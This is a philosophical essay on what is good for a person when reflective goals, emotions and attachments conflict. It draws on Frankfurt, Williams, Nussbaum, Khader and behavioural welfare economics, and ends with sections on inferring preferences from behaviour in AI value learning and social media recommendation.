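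If Bykvist is right, Mara's present ranking of the two lives matters only as evidence of how much she would like each one while living it. This is a greater challenge to reflective goals than the one from dementia, because it applies even if she has made no mistake. But his model assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life she might lead, and he says it doesn't settle conflicts between earlier and later attitudes. So it doesn't resolve what to do about Margo, whose attitudes changed partway through her life.

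### Choices that nobody can imagine in advance

The woman in Bykvist's example at least knows how she would feel. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people facing some major decisions can't know this. Paul thinks nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own until they have one, though couples considering a first child often try to imagine it when deciding whether they want one. She calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because it teaches a person something they couldn't have learned any other way. Having a child may also be personally transformative, meaning that it changes what the parent cares about most.

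If Paul is right, a prospective mother can't work out how much she would value being a parent by imagining it, however long she tries, so she can't use that method to decide rationally. She also can't simply rely on her present values, because the person who will live with the result may have different ones. Paul doesn't conclude that having children is irrational, and suggests that people can instead ask whether they want to find out what it is like and who they will become.

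Richard Pettigrew has replied that a person can decide rationally without knowing how she would value an outcome, because she can treat this like anything else she is uncertain about. Suppose a woman would value a life without children at 4. From talking to parents who resemble her, she thinks there is a 70% chance that she would value having a child at 8 and a 30% chance that she would value it at −2. The expected value of having a child is then 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−2) = 5, which is higher than 4, so she has some reason to have a child even though she can't imagine what it would be like.

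Paul has objected that what is true of other parents may not be true of a woman deciding whether to have a child, and that relying on statistics leaves her own point of view out of one of the most personal choices of her life. The first objection is a reason to treat the probabilities with care, but not to abandon them. The second seems stronger. A woman might be certain that she would adore her child and still not want to become someone who cares less about her music. Pettigrew's calculation can include that wish only if she first decides how much weight to give her present values relative to her future ones. Still, his reply shows that she can choose sensibly, and that the best evidence about her future feelings may come from other people rather than her own reflection.

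### When the reflective standpoint should prevail

A woman who signs a self-binding directive and the healthy Margo are both calm when they write their instructions, but there is a much stronger case for following the first woman's. She has been ill before, and she can say afterwards whether her doctors did the right thing. The healthy Margo may never have known what dementia was like, and she won't recover to judge how she was treated. If Franklin-Hall is right, her instructions may still have some weight, but the fact that she was thinking clearly then and isn't now is not enough to justify following them.

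The case of the Parkinson's patient shows why we should distinguish the right to decide from what is decided. If we trust his clear judgement over his manic one, he may still choose mania when his judgement is clear. A rule that puts reflection first also doesn't help the woman who might marry, because she could reflect equally well married or single and reach opposite conclusions.

Mara isn't ill, and nobody expects her to lose her judgement. Suppose she takes the post and, after a year abroad, wants to go home. She will remember why she accepted, and she will know things about the work and about missing her father that she can't know now. Her wish to go home may begin as a feeling on a bad evening, but if she still wants to go after a few good ones, she will have changed her mind, and the weeks she spent deciding to accept will be no reason to stay.

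## Attachments and the social origins of values

If Mara wants to come home after a year abroad, it will be hard to say whether her wish is a feeling or a judgement. She is attached to her father and misses his jokes. She also thinks a cough at his age needs a doctor, and she saves her leave for the winter, when his chest is worst. Anyone separating her reflective goals from her emotions would have to count missing him as an emotion and saving her leave as a reflective goal, though both come from loving him.

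Buss (2022) explains in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency* how an attachment can shape judgement. A woman committed to being a good enough daughter will see her mother's illness as a reason to make sure her mother gets good care, and as requiring some real effort to help. Her ideal is part of the point of view from which the illness looks like a reason, and she doesn't usually work the reason out from the ideal. So when Mara calmly lists her considerations, she includes her father's lungs but not those of her neighbour's father. Buss also argues that each such ideal makes its own demands, independently of the others, so a person can face demands that she can't meet together. If so, Mara's conflict doesn't show that she has thought too little.

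### Caring without reflection

Jaworska's view that a dementia patient who cares about something still has a standpoint of his own is part of a general reply to Frankfurt. In *Caring and Internality*, Jaworska (2007) points out that young children also care about things, although they hardly reflect on their motives, and concludes that an attitude can be a person's own without any reflection or evaluation. *Marginal Agents*, a student essay on her work (Packard 2023), reports a further argument that people sometimes discover that they care about something, as a man might when his brother falls ill, and that they couldn't discover this if caring required them to endorse it first.

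The emotions that make up caring belong together because they all depend on how one thing is faring. If Mara is afraid of what a scan will show, she will be relieved if it is clear and grieve if it isn't. A craving for a cigarette isn't tied to other emotions in this way, because the smoker doesn't care how the cigarette is faring.

Jaworska thinks a person can't be a passive bystander to her own caring in the way an unwilling addict is to his craving. If she is right, Mara's attachment is her own even on days when she wishes it away. That is a good reason not to treat it as interference with her real view. But as with robust desires, the fact that the attachment is hers doesn't make it good for her to act on.

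### Love as a source of reasons

Frankfurt later gave love a more basic role than reflection, arguing in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005) that practical reason gets its authority from love. Something is important, he says, only if it makes an important difference, so we can't establish that anything is important unless we already know which differences are. He thinks this regress can stop only at what a person actually cares about. Someone who suspended all her cares would have no way to begin deciding what to care about.

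Frankfurt uses "love" to mean a concern for something's existence and good that a person can't help having, that isn't a means to anything else, and that allows no substitute for its object. Parents' love makes their children valuable to them, and it doesn't usually arise from noticing how valuable the children are. In Frankfurt's view, love doesn't need reasons, but it gives a person reasons to act. If Mara loves her father and believes that a humidifier would help him breathe, she already has a reason to buy one.

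On Frankfurt's view, a person can still learn through reflection that she has misunderstood herself, what she loves, or what loving it will require. She may also learn which of two things she loves more. But once she has learned as much as possible about all this, he thinks there is nothing else to get right.

The regress argument may prove less than it is meant to. A chemist has to start from beliefs she already holds, but that doesn't mean chemistry is about her beliefs. Similarly, Mara has to start from what she cares about, but other things might be worth caring about even if she doesn't care about them.

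Frankfurt and Jaworska also disagree about what love is. He says its core is a matter of the will, and that strong feelings usually accompany it but aren't essential. Suppose Mara paid her father's bills, visited every Sunday and made sure she went on wanting to, but felt nothing when he was in pain. By Frankfurt's definition she might love him, whereas most people would call her dutiful. *Five Theses About Caring* argues instead that caring is a distinct kind of state, which animals can share and which isn't reducible to belief, desire or emotion. On all of these views, an attachment is not a passing feeling that a person could set aside before deciding.

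The idea that love allows no substitute helps Mara a little. Another agency's post would suit her almost as well as this one, so she probably loves hydrology rather than the job, whereas she has only one father. But Frankfurt also says that love need not include a wish for union with the person one loves. Love for her father requires concern for his good, which her brother and a visiting nurse might look after as well as she could. On this view, love does not require her wish to sit with him in the evenings, although that may be what matters most to her.

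To keep his discussion simple, Frankfurt assumes that a lover is never in conflict. In a footnote he acknowledges that a person may have conflicts she can't resolve, and says she must then radically separate part of herself from the rest or endure the turmoil. He doesn't offer advice that would help Mara.

### Williams on reasons for living

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people can't weigh some of their attachments in reflection, because those attachments give them a reason to go on living at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) describes much of his work as an attempt to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values, cares and projects.

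In his essay "Persons, Character and Morality", he relied on a distinction between two kinds of desire. Some desires assume that a person will be alive. If I am here tomorrow, I will want lunch, but lunch is no reason to be here. Other desires do give such a reason, as when a man wants to see his daughter grow up. Williams called these categorical desires, and called the most important projects built on them ground projects. His argument runs roughly as follows:

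1. A person has an interest in going on living only because of her ground projects.
2. An impartial theory may tell her to give up those projects whenever that would produce more good overall.
3. It would then ask her to give up what makes her care about being in the world that it wants to improve.
4. It is unreasonable to demand this of her.

Williams was attacking impartial theories of morality, especially utilitarianism, but his argument is also relevant to well-being. An informed adviser who counts a woman's love for her children as one item in the total of what is good for her may leave out what makes her care about that total.

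Frankfurt replies that Williams is wrong to think our projects give us our reason to go on living, except perhaps when we are seriously depressed. He thinks the rest of us already want to live, and look for worthwhile projects because we would prefer not to be bored. When a man defends himself against an attacker, we grant that he had a reason to do so without asking about his projects. This seems right about ordinary motivation. But the love of living, which Frankfurt puts in place of projects, is also an attachment that people have before they deliberate. So Frankfurt and Williams agree that some attachments come before deliberation, though they disagree about which ones.

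Neither view settles which option Mara should choose. Williams accepted that most people have a network of projects, and that they would have to lose most of it before life lost its meaning. Mara would still have plenty to live for if she gave up either the post or the winters with her father. The argument protects her attachments as a whole, but she can still weigh any one of them against the others.

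### Rawls's bare persons

In 1982, the political philosopher John Rawls objected to theories that rank everyone's satisfaction on one public scale. He thought these theories treat people as "bare persons", who would consider any new aims and abandon any loyalty if doing so promised more satisfaction overall.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, adapts a story from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A man loves his spouse Sam, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace these attachments with new tastes and give him a more satisfied life. In Arneson's version, the new tastes are for casual sex, sermons, mindless work and television. The essay substitutes a passion for reading science, so that the new life isn't shabby, and stipulates that the man has no false beliefs in either life. If satisfaction is all that matters, he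 should take the pill. The essay argues that if he would prefer to keep Sam, taking the pill would be worse for him.

By refusing the pill, he is not neglecting his future attitudes in the way a smoker does when she ignores how she will feel at sixty. The smoker will be sixty whether or not she thinks about it, but the attitudes that favour the pill will exist only if he takes it, so he wrongs no part of himself by refusing. This is also a problem for Bykvist's proposal that we compare how much a person would like each life while living it. That proposal seems to favour the pill, unless the new tastes fail Bykvist's requirement that attitudes be autonomous.

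The essay's view also has a drawback. A man used to living alone might come to love having friends, but on this view the affection he would feel for them can't by itself make up for any loss to his present attitudes. The essay mentions a compromise on which new attitudes count but the gain has to be large, and rejects it for imposing too much on the person. The compromise seems closer to how people think about emigrating or having children, when they expect to form new attachments and give them some weight in advance.

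### An attachment to an abusive partner

Those who reject Rawls's objection can point out that people ought to give up some loyalties. Irene, another invented example, lives with a man who hits her every few months. She worries about his drinking, is proud of him when he stays sober for a week, and plans her days around his shifts. On Jaworska's account, she cares about him, and the caring is her own. She may also have an ideal of the loyal wife that leads her to see his temper as a reason for patience. Buss allows that such ideals can be badly mistaken, since someone could be committed to being a good enough Mafiosa.

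Rawls's objection doesn't require Irene to stay. He criticised people who would trade any loyalty for a higher total, but Irene could leave for things she already cares about, such as her sister and not being afraid in her own kitchen. The essay on the pill accepts that people can be wrong about their own good when they neglect some of their feelings. If Irene has decided, after calm thought, that marriage is for life, her fear would be evidence against that reflective goal.

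Frankfurt excludes dependency and obsession from what he calls love, but this may not settle Irene's case, because she could depend on her partner and also sincerely want things to go well for him. His definition is more useful in not requiring love to include a wish to be together. Irene can live in a flat across town and still hope that her partner stops drinking. Her love gives her reasons to help him, but staying may not do that.

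Suppose instead that Irene's partner has gradually cut her off from her sister and friends, and that she no longer minds being hit. Frankfurt thinks people can't be wholly indifferent to injury or chronic suffering, but he grants that someone conceivably might be. If Irene were, her friends couldn't appeal to anything she now cares about. They would need a standard she doesn't share, or some reason to discount attitudes her partner has produced.

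### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) as his model for adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to restricted options. The fox's judgement is calm, but it relieves his frustration, and he doesn't know why he made it. If Mara had turned down two earlier posts because of her father, she might by now sincerely believe that fieldwork abroad is overrated, and thinking it over calmly might only confirm the belief.

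Elster distinguished this process from learning and from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as the Stoics recommended. One sign of the difference is whether the new preference lasts when the lost option returns. A person who has learned something tends to keep her new preference, but the fox would want the grapes again if he could reach them. Mara could ask herself whether fieldwork would still seem overrated if her father were well.

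In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum argued that some adaptation does people good and that Elster's account misses some bad cases. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea because it is impossible, and are better off for it. A woman who has never had any schooling may have no frustrated wish to study that could return. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot.

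Nussbaum judges preferences partly by their content. She is suspicious of a preference that leads someone to accept life without central capabilities, such as bodily safety or the chance of an education. This gives a clear answer about Irene even if Irene no longer minds. But it also means that a woman's own reflection doesn't settle what is good for her, because she might reject Nussbaum's list after careful thought. Nussbaum limits this conflict by asking only that people be able to do the things on her list, so a woman with enough food may still choose to fast.

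Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), also appeals to human flourishing, but warns against assuming that people with adaptive preferences can't think for themselves. She is troubled by preferences that conflict with people's basic flourishing, that they formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that they would probably change after scrutiny and under better conditions. A woman who feeds her husband and sons before herself may believe that she deserves less, in which case an argument about equality might help her. Or she may have worked out that the household lives on her husband's wages and that she would lose her home if she complained, in which case she needs an income.

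Khader therefore wants outsiders to talk to people before deciding what is wrong with their preferences. Her prediction that those preferences would change under better conditions is harder to use, because, given the psychological immune system, a later change of mind may show only that people have adapted again.

### The argument from origins

It is tempting to dismiss Irene's loyalty with a simpler argument about where it came from:

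1. If other people instilled a value in someone, the value is not her own.
2. A value that is not her own has no authority over what is good for her.
3. Other people instilled Irene's loyalty in her.
4. So her loyalty has no authority over what is good for her.

This argument would discard too much. Mara's ambition began with a drought, but it also came partly from a teacher who lent her maps and from her father, who told her that no job in their town was worth staying for. Her father also taught her that families look after their own, so the argument would discard both her reflective goal and the attachment that opposes it. It would also discard her habit of thinking things over calmly, which she learned at school, and the critic's own belief in independence, which he presumably learned from someone else.

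A value's history can be evidence about whether to trust it. A father who teaches his daughter to swim can see whether she enjoys it, and may stop if she hates it. Irene's partner, by contrast, hid her sister's letters, which would have made her more loyal to him whether or not loyalty was good for her, so her confidence in her loyalty is poor evidence that it is good for her. Frankfurt says that what counts is how we now define and manage ourselves, and not "the story of how we came to be", but he was writing about responsibility for one's character rather than whether to trust one's values.

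### Relational theories of autonomy

Relational theories of autonomy start from the fact that everyone's values depend on other people. Their defenders, including Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, reject the idea that a self-governing person is someone who has escaped influence. In *Personal Love and Intimacy*, Helm likewise objects that Western thought tends to assume people govern themselves most fully on their own. He thinks that close attachment to another person is a kind of identification, and that identifying with oneself in this way constitutes one's own identity.

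On a modest version of the theory, relationships help people develop and use the abilities they need. Packard retells Jaworska's example of Mrs Rogoff, an excellent cook who developed dementia in her early eighties. She still cared deeply about her reputation and became upset when her housekeeper, Fran, took over the cooking, so Fran found her small tasks in the kitchen. With Fran's help, Mrs Rogoff could still act on something she valued. *Rethinking autonomy in Alzheimer's disease* makes the more general point that people with the disease depend on others, as everybody does.

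On a stronger version of this view, autonomy consists partly in a person's standing among others. Marina Oshana imagines a former doctor who, out of religious conviction, embraces a life of complete obedience under a regime like the Taliban's. Oshana denies that this woman is autonomous, however content she is, because other people now control whether she may work, travel or live differently. That seems a fair description of her situation, but it doesn't show that her faith isn't her own, just as a prisoner's lack of control over his life doesn't show that his convictions aren't his own.

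### Christman's test

John Christman proposed testing a person's value by asking how she would react to learning how she came by it. In the version in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), the value passes if she could reflect on its history without distortion and not feel alienated from it. Feeling alienated means not only disagreeing with the value but also feeling it as a constraint and wanting to be rid of it. So a test that philosophers might use to certify someone's reflective goals depends partly on her emotions.

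The test avoids the mistake of rejecting every value learned from other people. Carlsmith's Betty would fail it, because she would disown her cause on learning that she took it up to impress a friend. Faith from an ordinary religious upbringing will often pass. A man whose parents took him to chapel every Sunday may realise that he would probably have been a Hindu if he had grown up in Chennai. He might find this unsettling at first, then go on praying, grateful to his parents. Another man, whose parents frightened him with stories of hell, might feel burdened by his faith and want to be free of it. The test gives different results for the two men even though they share a creed, which seems right if we want to know whether each man's faith is his own.

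Oshana's former doctor also passes Christman's test for autonomy, because she knows how she came to her beliefs and is at peace with them. Christman accepts that willingly obedient people can be autonomous, partly because denying it would make it easier for others to ignore what they say.

A harder case is a woman whose family kept her out of school so that she would never question obedience. Suppose she learns this and says they were wise. Christman could answer that her upbringing damaged her ability to reflect, so her approval doesn't count. But if she reasons well about everything else, her approval may be the only sign of damage. Both she and the man from the chapel judge their upbringing by values it gave them. To distinguish the two, we would have to look beyond their reactions and ask whether each can read what critics say, knows anyone who has left, and could leave without losing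 a home and a family.

Even a correct answer about autonomy wouldn't settle what is good for these people. The former doctor's obedience may be fully autonomous and still deprive her of work she did well. A pianist who learns that her mother made her practise to impress the neighbours may lose all her pleasure in playing and be worse off for it.

Suppose an aunt tells Mara that her father encouraged her career because he had given up an engineering course to nurse his own mother. Mara also realises that the relatives who told her a child should stay near ageing parents never said it to her brother. She might be touched by her father's reasons and angry about the advice, and stop believing that she in particular has a duty to stay. She would probably still want to spend the winter with her father.

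## Inferring a person's real preferences from inconsistent choices

Mara's aunt can ask her what she wants and why, but economists who advise governments usually know only what people choose. People often choose differently when nothing they care about has changed. This is a problem for the traditional approach in economics, which assumes that choices reveal stable preferences and that satisfying those preferences is good for people.

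In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money gave the mug a median value of $3.12. Those who received a mug first, and then said at what prices they would sell it back, gave it a median value of $7.12. Everyone would go home with either a mug or some money, so it seems irrational for the two values to differ so much. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that we can't tell from this whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high. They also describe a study in which workers picked a free snack that would arrive a week later. More of them picked something unhealthy in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than after lunch.

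### Removing the mistakes

Many behavioural economists, who study how people's choices depart from standard models of rationality, treat inconsistent choices as mistakes. They try to work out what a person would have chosen without the mistakes and use the resulting "purified" preferences to judge what is good for the person.

One method, which Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed, is to discard the choices people made when they couldn't pay attention or process information properly, and keep only the rankings on which the remaining choices agree. Suppose Mara chooses to go when she is calm and to stay when she is sad. An economist who thinks sadness impairs her would discard the choices she made when sad and conclude that she prefers to go, while one who doesn't think so would keep them and find no ranking between going and staying.

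Another method is to correct the choices. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues imagine a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who had earlier given inconsistent answers to a survey about gambles involving his health. The doctor first fits a model to his answers in which he misjudges probabilities and gives extra weight to losses. She then replaces those two features with the values that standard decision theory prescribes and uses the corrected model to choose for him.

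The correction depends on knowing which part of the model is the mistake. If the students who owned mugs gave too much weight to losing them, a mug is really worth $3.12 to them. If the other students failed to appreciate a mug they had never held, $7.12 is closer. We can sometimes identify the mistake, as when energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices and households fail to pick the cheapest tariff, which happens often. We can safely call that a mistake because the tariffs can be ranked by price, regardless of what anyone thinks of them. There is no such independent ranking for mugs or for Mara's two options.

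### Nudges and the cafeteria

Purified preferences matter in politics because of nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented, without taking any away. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front, so she can't just give customers what they would choose on their own. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should arrange the food to make customers better off, "as judged by themselves".

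On one view, someone deciding what is good for customers should go by what the customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This standard resembles the idealised preferences described by philosophers like Railton, although economists try to infer them from data.

The phrase "as judged by themselves" is meant to distinguish a nudge from ordinary paternalism. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate is overruling something the child really wants. The cafeteria director is supposed to be helping adults do what they would want to do if they thought clearly. She can honestly claim to be doing that if customers have a settled preference for fruit and the display only distracts them from it, but otherwise she is acting on her own opinion about whether they should eat cake.

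### A rational agent inside a shell

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats each human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them through inattention, poor memory and weak will. Economists then try to recover the agent's preferences by correcting for these distortions. Infante and colleagues think this method would make sense only if people were literally built this way, which nobody believes.

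They object that the inner agent's preferences are hard to discover, and they also see no general reason to think that such preferences exist. A psychologist can explain that Joe, an ordinary customer, takes the cake when it is at the front because its position draws his attention to how good it would taste. But that explanation doesn't establish a correct amount of attention to pay to taste. Some economists point to theories that divide the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2, and treat System 2 as the rational agent. But System 2 evolved later and may work mainly by supporting System 1, so we can't assume that it could produce a complete set of preferences on its own.

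To test the idea, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may still not determine which is better for him, all things considered. If they don't, and he feels inclined to take whichever is at the front, he makes no reasoning error by taking it. He could decide always to rank his options, but then he would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held that ranking all along.

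This seems right about a single lunch, but it is less convincing when one option is much worse. If Joe had a severe nut allergy and the cake contained almonds, SuperReasoner would refuse it wherever it was placed. So the argument suggests that people have fewer purified preferences than the method requires, but it doesn't rule them out altogether.

### Hausman's reply and Joe in front of the mirror

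The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purification more cautiously. He thinks that preferences are evidence about well-being but do not constitute it, and he worries that nudges can reduce people's control over their own choices. But he denies that purification needs an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts about the actual Joe are enough to show that health matters more to him than sweets, and that choosing the cake is a mistake by his own standards.

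Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer by adding detail. Their Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that a person can be too much of a slave to their resolutions. When he is hungry and looking at the cake, he weighs all this and chooses the cake. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he weighs it differently and regrets the cake. But if he had found at the till that he had only enough money for fruit, he might have regretted that too. Asking Joe which situation shows his real self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

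Hausman's evidence would be stronger if Joe regretted the cake in almost every situation except the queue, including when he was neither hungry nor looking in a mirror. Even then, we would need a reason to rely on the attitude he has most often. Mara is calm more often than she is sad, but she may think about her father less when she is calm.

### Coherence among attitudes

A later defence of purification defines a person's purified preferences as the ones she would have if we changed as few of her attitudes as possible to make them all fit together. Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires him to choose fruit, and believes that he can, yet he intends to choose cake. If we replace that last intention with an intention to choose fruit, his attitudes fit together. This definition involves no claims about how people reason. A friend could have pointed out the mismatch, so we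 don't have to suppose that a hidden part of Joe worked it out.

This deals with the psychological objection quite well. But Joe would be just as coherent if he stopped intending to stay healthy, which is also a single change. Defenders can reply that health is usually good for people, and let this break the tie. That seems reasonable, especially if they treat purified preferences only as evidence about well-being. The verdict then no longer rests on Joe's judgement alone, though Thaler and Sunstein had promised it would. For Mara, the same method might replace her reluctance to sign with willingness, or drop her plan to go. Work and family are both usually good for people, so knowing this doesn't break the tie.

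Preference purification means inferring a person's true preferences from incoherent choices. It has to assume that these preferences don't depend on context. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, argue that this assumption is hard to justify when the person's behaviour varies with context. They suggest that there may be no general way to infer true preferences from such choices.

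### Why choices alone can't settle it

The same problem arises in building an AI system that learns what people want by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot work out what a person wants from behavior alone, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

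"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as a goal and a planner. The goal, *R*, gives a score to every action in every situation. The planner, *p*, is whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including all the person's biases. A goal and a planner fit the person's behaviour, *π*, if *p*(*R*) = *π*. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner makes them fit. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces *π* whatever the goal is. Other planners would also work, and some look less contrived.

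Suppose the agency gives Mara a few more months, and every evening a friend asks her which option she would choose if she had to decide that night. She chooses to stay on 80% of the evenings when she is sad and 30% of the evenings when she is calm. We can convert these figures to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between her chance of choosing to stay and her chance of choosing to go. Zero means both choices are equally likely, and a positive number favours staying. Her log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39 when she is sad and ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 when she is calm, a difference of 2.23 (calculated before rounding).

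Suppose her log-odds are the sum of a real preference and an error that depends on her mood. The table gives three ways to divide the log-odds into these two parts.

| | Real preference for staying | Error when sad | Error when calm | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness misleads her | −0.85 | +2.23 | 0 | Go |
| Calm misleads her | +1.39 | 0 | −2.23 | Stay |
| Both mislead her equally | +0.27 | +1.12 | −1.12 | Stay, by a little |

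In the top row, Mara really wants to go, but sadness pushes her toward staying. In the second, she really wants to stay, but on calm evenings she underestimates how much. Apart from rounding, every row predicts that she will choose to stay on 80% of sad evenings and 30% of calm ones. If the friend kept asking for ten years, he would know those percentages more precisely but be no closer to knowing which row was right. Even a real preference of +5 would fit her choices if both errors were large enough to cancel it.

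Evidence supports more than one row, since strong emotions narrow people's attention and calm people underestimate the intensity of emotions. But Mara may have no single preference beneath her moods, in which case every row is wrong. Infante and colleagues would take that possibility seriously.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work for inferring a person's preferences from her choices. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and some absurd explanations of her behavior have very short programs. In one, she has no goals and just happens to behave as she does. In another, she is perfectly rational, and her only goal is to do exactly what she does. In a third, she is perfectly irrational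 and hates everything she does.

A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour can also easily be reversed by negating both the goal and the planner. The new planner does with a goal what the old one would have done with its opposite, so the behaviour stays the same. Because the reversed program is hardly any longer, an observer who relies on simplicity can't tell whether a woman who visits her father on Sundays loves him, or can't stand him and consistently fails to stay away.

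Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation we would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each of a person's biases and its strength. Their results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, a term they admit has no settled definition.

We may still be able to know what other people want, since we make such judgements all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. We don't learn these from observation alone. For example, most people would discount a choice that rests on a false belief. If Mara chooses to stay on sad evenings because she forgets that her brother is moving in with their father, we have good reason to favour the top row of the table. But her friend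 would have to find out what she was thinking and assume that forgetting makes a choice less truly hers.

He could ask her which mood to trust. This would be sensible, but he would have to interpret her answer like the rest of her behaviour, and she might answer differently on a sad evening.

### A bowl of crisps and a social media feed

Companies that run social media platforms have far more data about choices than any economist, and they use it to decide what to show people. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host. A guest has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that he loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If he had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

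In their model, each user has two systems. System 1 is impulsive, and if a post appeals to it, the user goes on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise, system 2, which looks ahead, decides whether to continue. System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform in the first place.

Suppose a user wants to see ten posts on an average visit. Each post is worth 2 to her while she is still interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth 1 to her elsewhere. Without system 1, she would stop after ten posts and gain 10. If each post has a 50% chance of drawing her on to the next, she will see one extra post on average and gain 9. At 90%, she will see nine extra posts and gain only 1. Engineers who measured only the length of her visits would see it rise from 11 posts to 19 between these two cases and think that she was enjoying herself more. At 95%, she would see 19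 extra posts and lose 9, so system 2 would lead her to delete her account and stay away.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so the problem in their model comes from treating what people do as what they want, not from greed. They acknowledge that one could say the user has two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to regard system 2's as the "actual" ones. The model needs this choice, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

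The assumption is natural for crisps, but system 1 stands for impulse, which isn't the same as emotion or attachment. Mara might mean to go to bed but stay up until one in the morning looking at old photographs of her father. By her system 2 preferences, the last half hour would be a loss, but she might have learned something from it about whether to go abroad.

### What people click on and what they say they want

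Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting user actions such as replying, sharing and lingering. Participants then rated the tweets from both lists in random order.

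The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the recent ones, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. They also left readers feeling somewhat worse about those opponents. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm chose their tweets, but Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

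The researchers also made a third list from the tweets that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may have contained more tweets that agreed with the person's views. So a feed that follows people's stated preferences might be more pleasant and more one-sided. This analysis was exploratory, and the study covered only a short list of tweets per person.

These results are good evidence that engagement and stated preferences differ, at least for political tweets, but they don't show that the stated preferences are the real ones. Someone might say she doesn't want to see angry tweets because they ruin her evening, or because she would like to be someone who isn't interested in them.

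People can also be wrong about what their choices depend on. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary work situations and asked in which one they would rather have an AI system draft their email. The situations differed in how urgent the email was, how much effort it would take to write, how important the other person was, and whether the request was routine. Across 750 choices, effort was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.597 with preference for help, while the correlation for urgency was about zero. But when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first on average.

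Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices with simple rules. A rule based on the participants' rankings was right 57.7% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that gave all four factors equal weight (58.9%). A rule based on their actual choices was right 61.3% of the time.

The difference is small, and the comparison somewhat favours the choices, because the researchers took the weights for the more successful rule from participants' choices in the same study. They also describe the participants' rankings as a complete inversion of their real preferences. This seems too strong, because the average ranks of urgency and effort were nearly tied, at 2.06 and 2.18. The rule based on rankings turned this near tie into weights of 40% and 30%.

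Still, the reasons people gave changed, with urgency coming up in about 20% of the explanations they wrote while choosing and 66% of their reflections at the end. Like the students who explained their choice of poster, they may have given a reason that was easy to think of or sounded respectable. The study suggests that someone can say which email she wants help with and be wrong about why. It doesn't show that people don't know what they want, since the choices were also just answers to hypothetical questions.

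### Values as strategies

The writer Kaj Sotala thinks there is a problem even with values that people state sincerely and consistently. A later project of Armstrong's aimed to combine a person's many partial preferences into a coherent whole, and Sotala objected that it dealt only with the surface of the mind. He borrows a comparison with computer games, in which a player controls a character. The character is everything we consciously experience, including the values we would list if asked. The player is an underlying learning process in the brain, which keeps changing the character according to what seems to work.

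On this view, many of our conscious values are strategies for getting something else. Sotala imagines someone who believes there should be as much cheesecake as possible. She believes this because she generally feels unsafe, and part of her brain has come to associate cheesecake with safety. An AI system correctly identifies her stated value and fills the world with cheesecake. She feels no safer, and her elaborate theories about the importance of cheesecake begin to seem hollow.

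Mara's ambition could be a little like this. Her father encouraged it, and she may have been trying to make him proud ever since. If so, she could get the post, do it well, and find it didn't give her what she hoped for.

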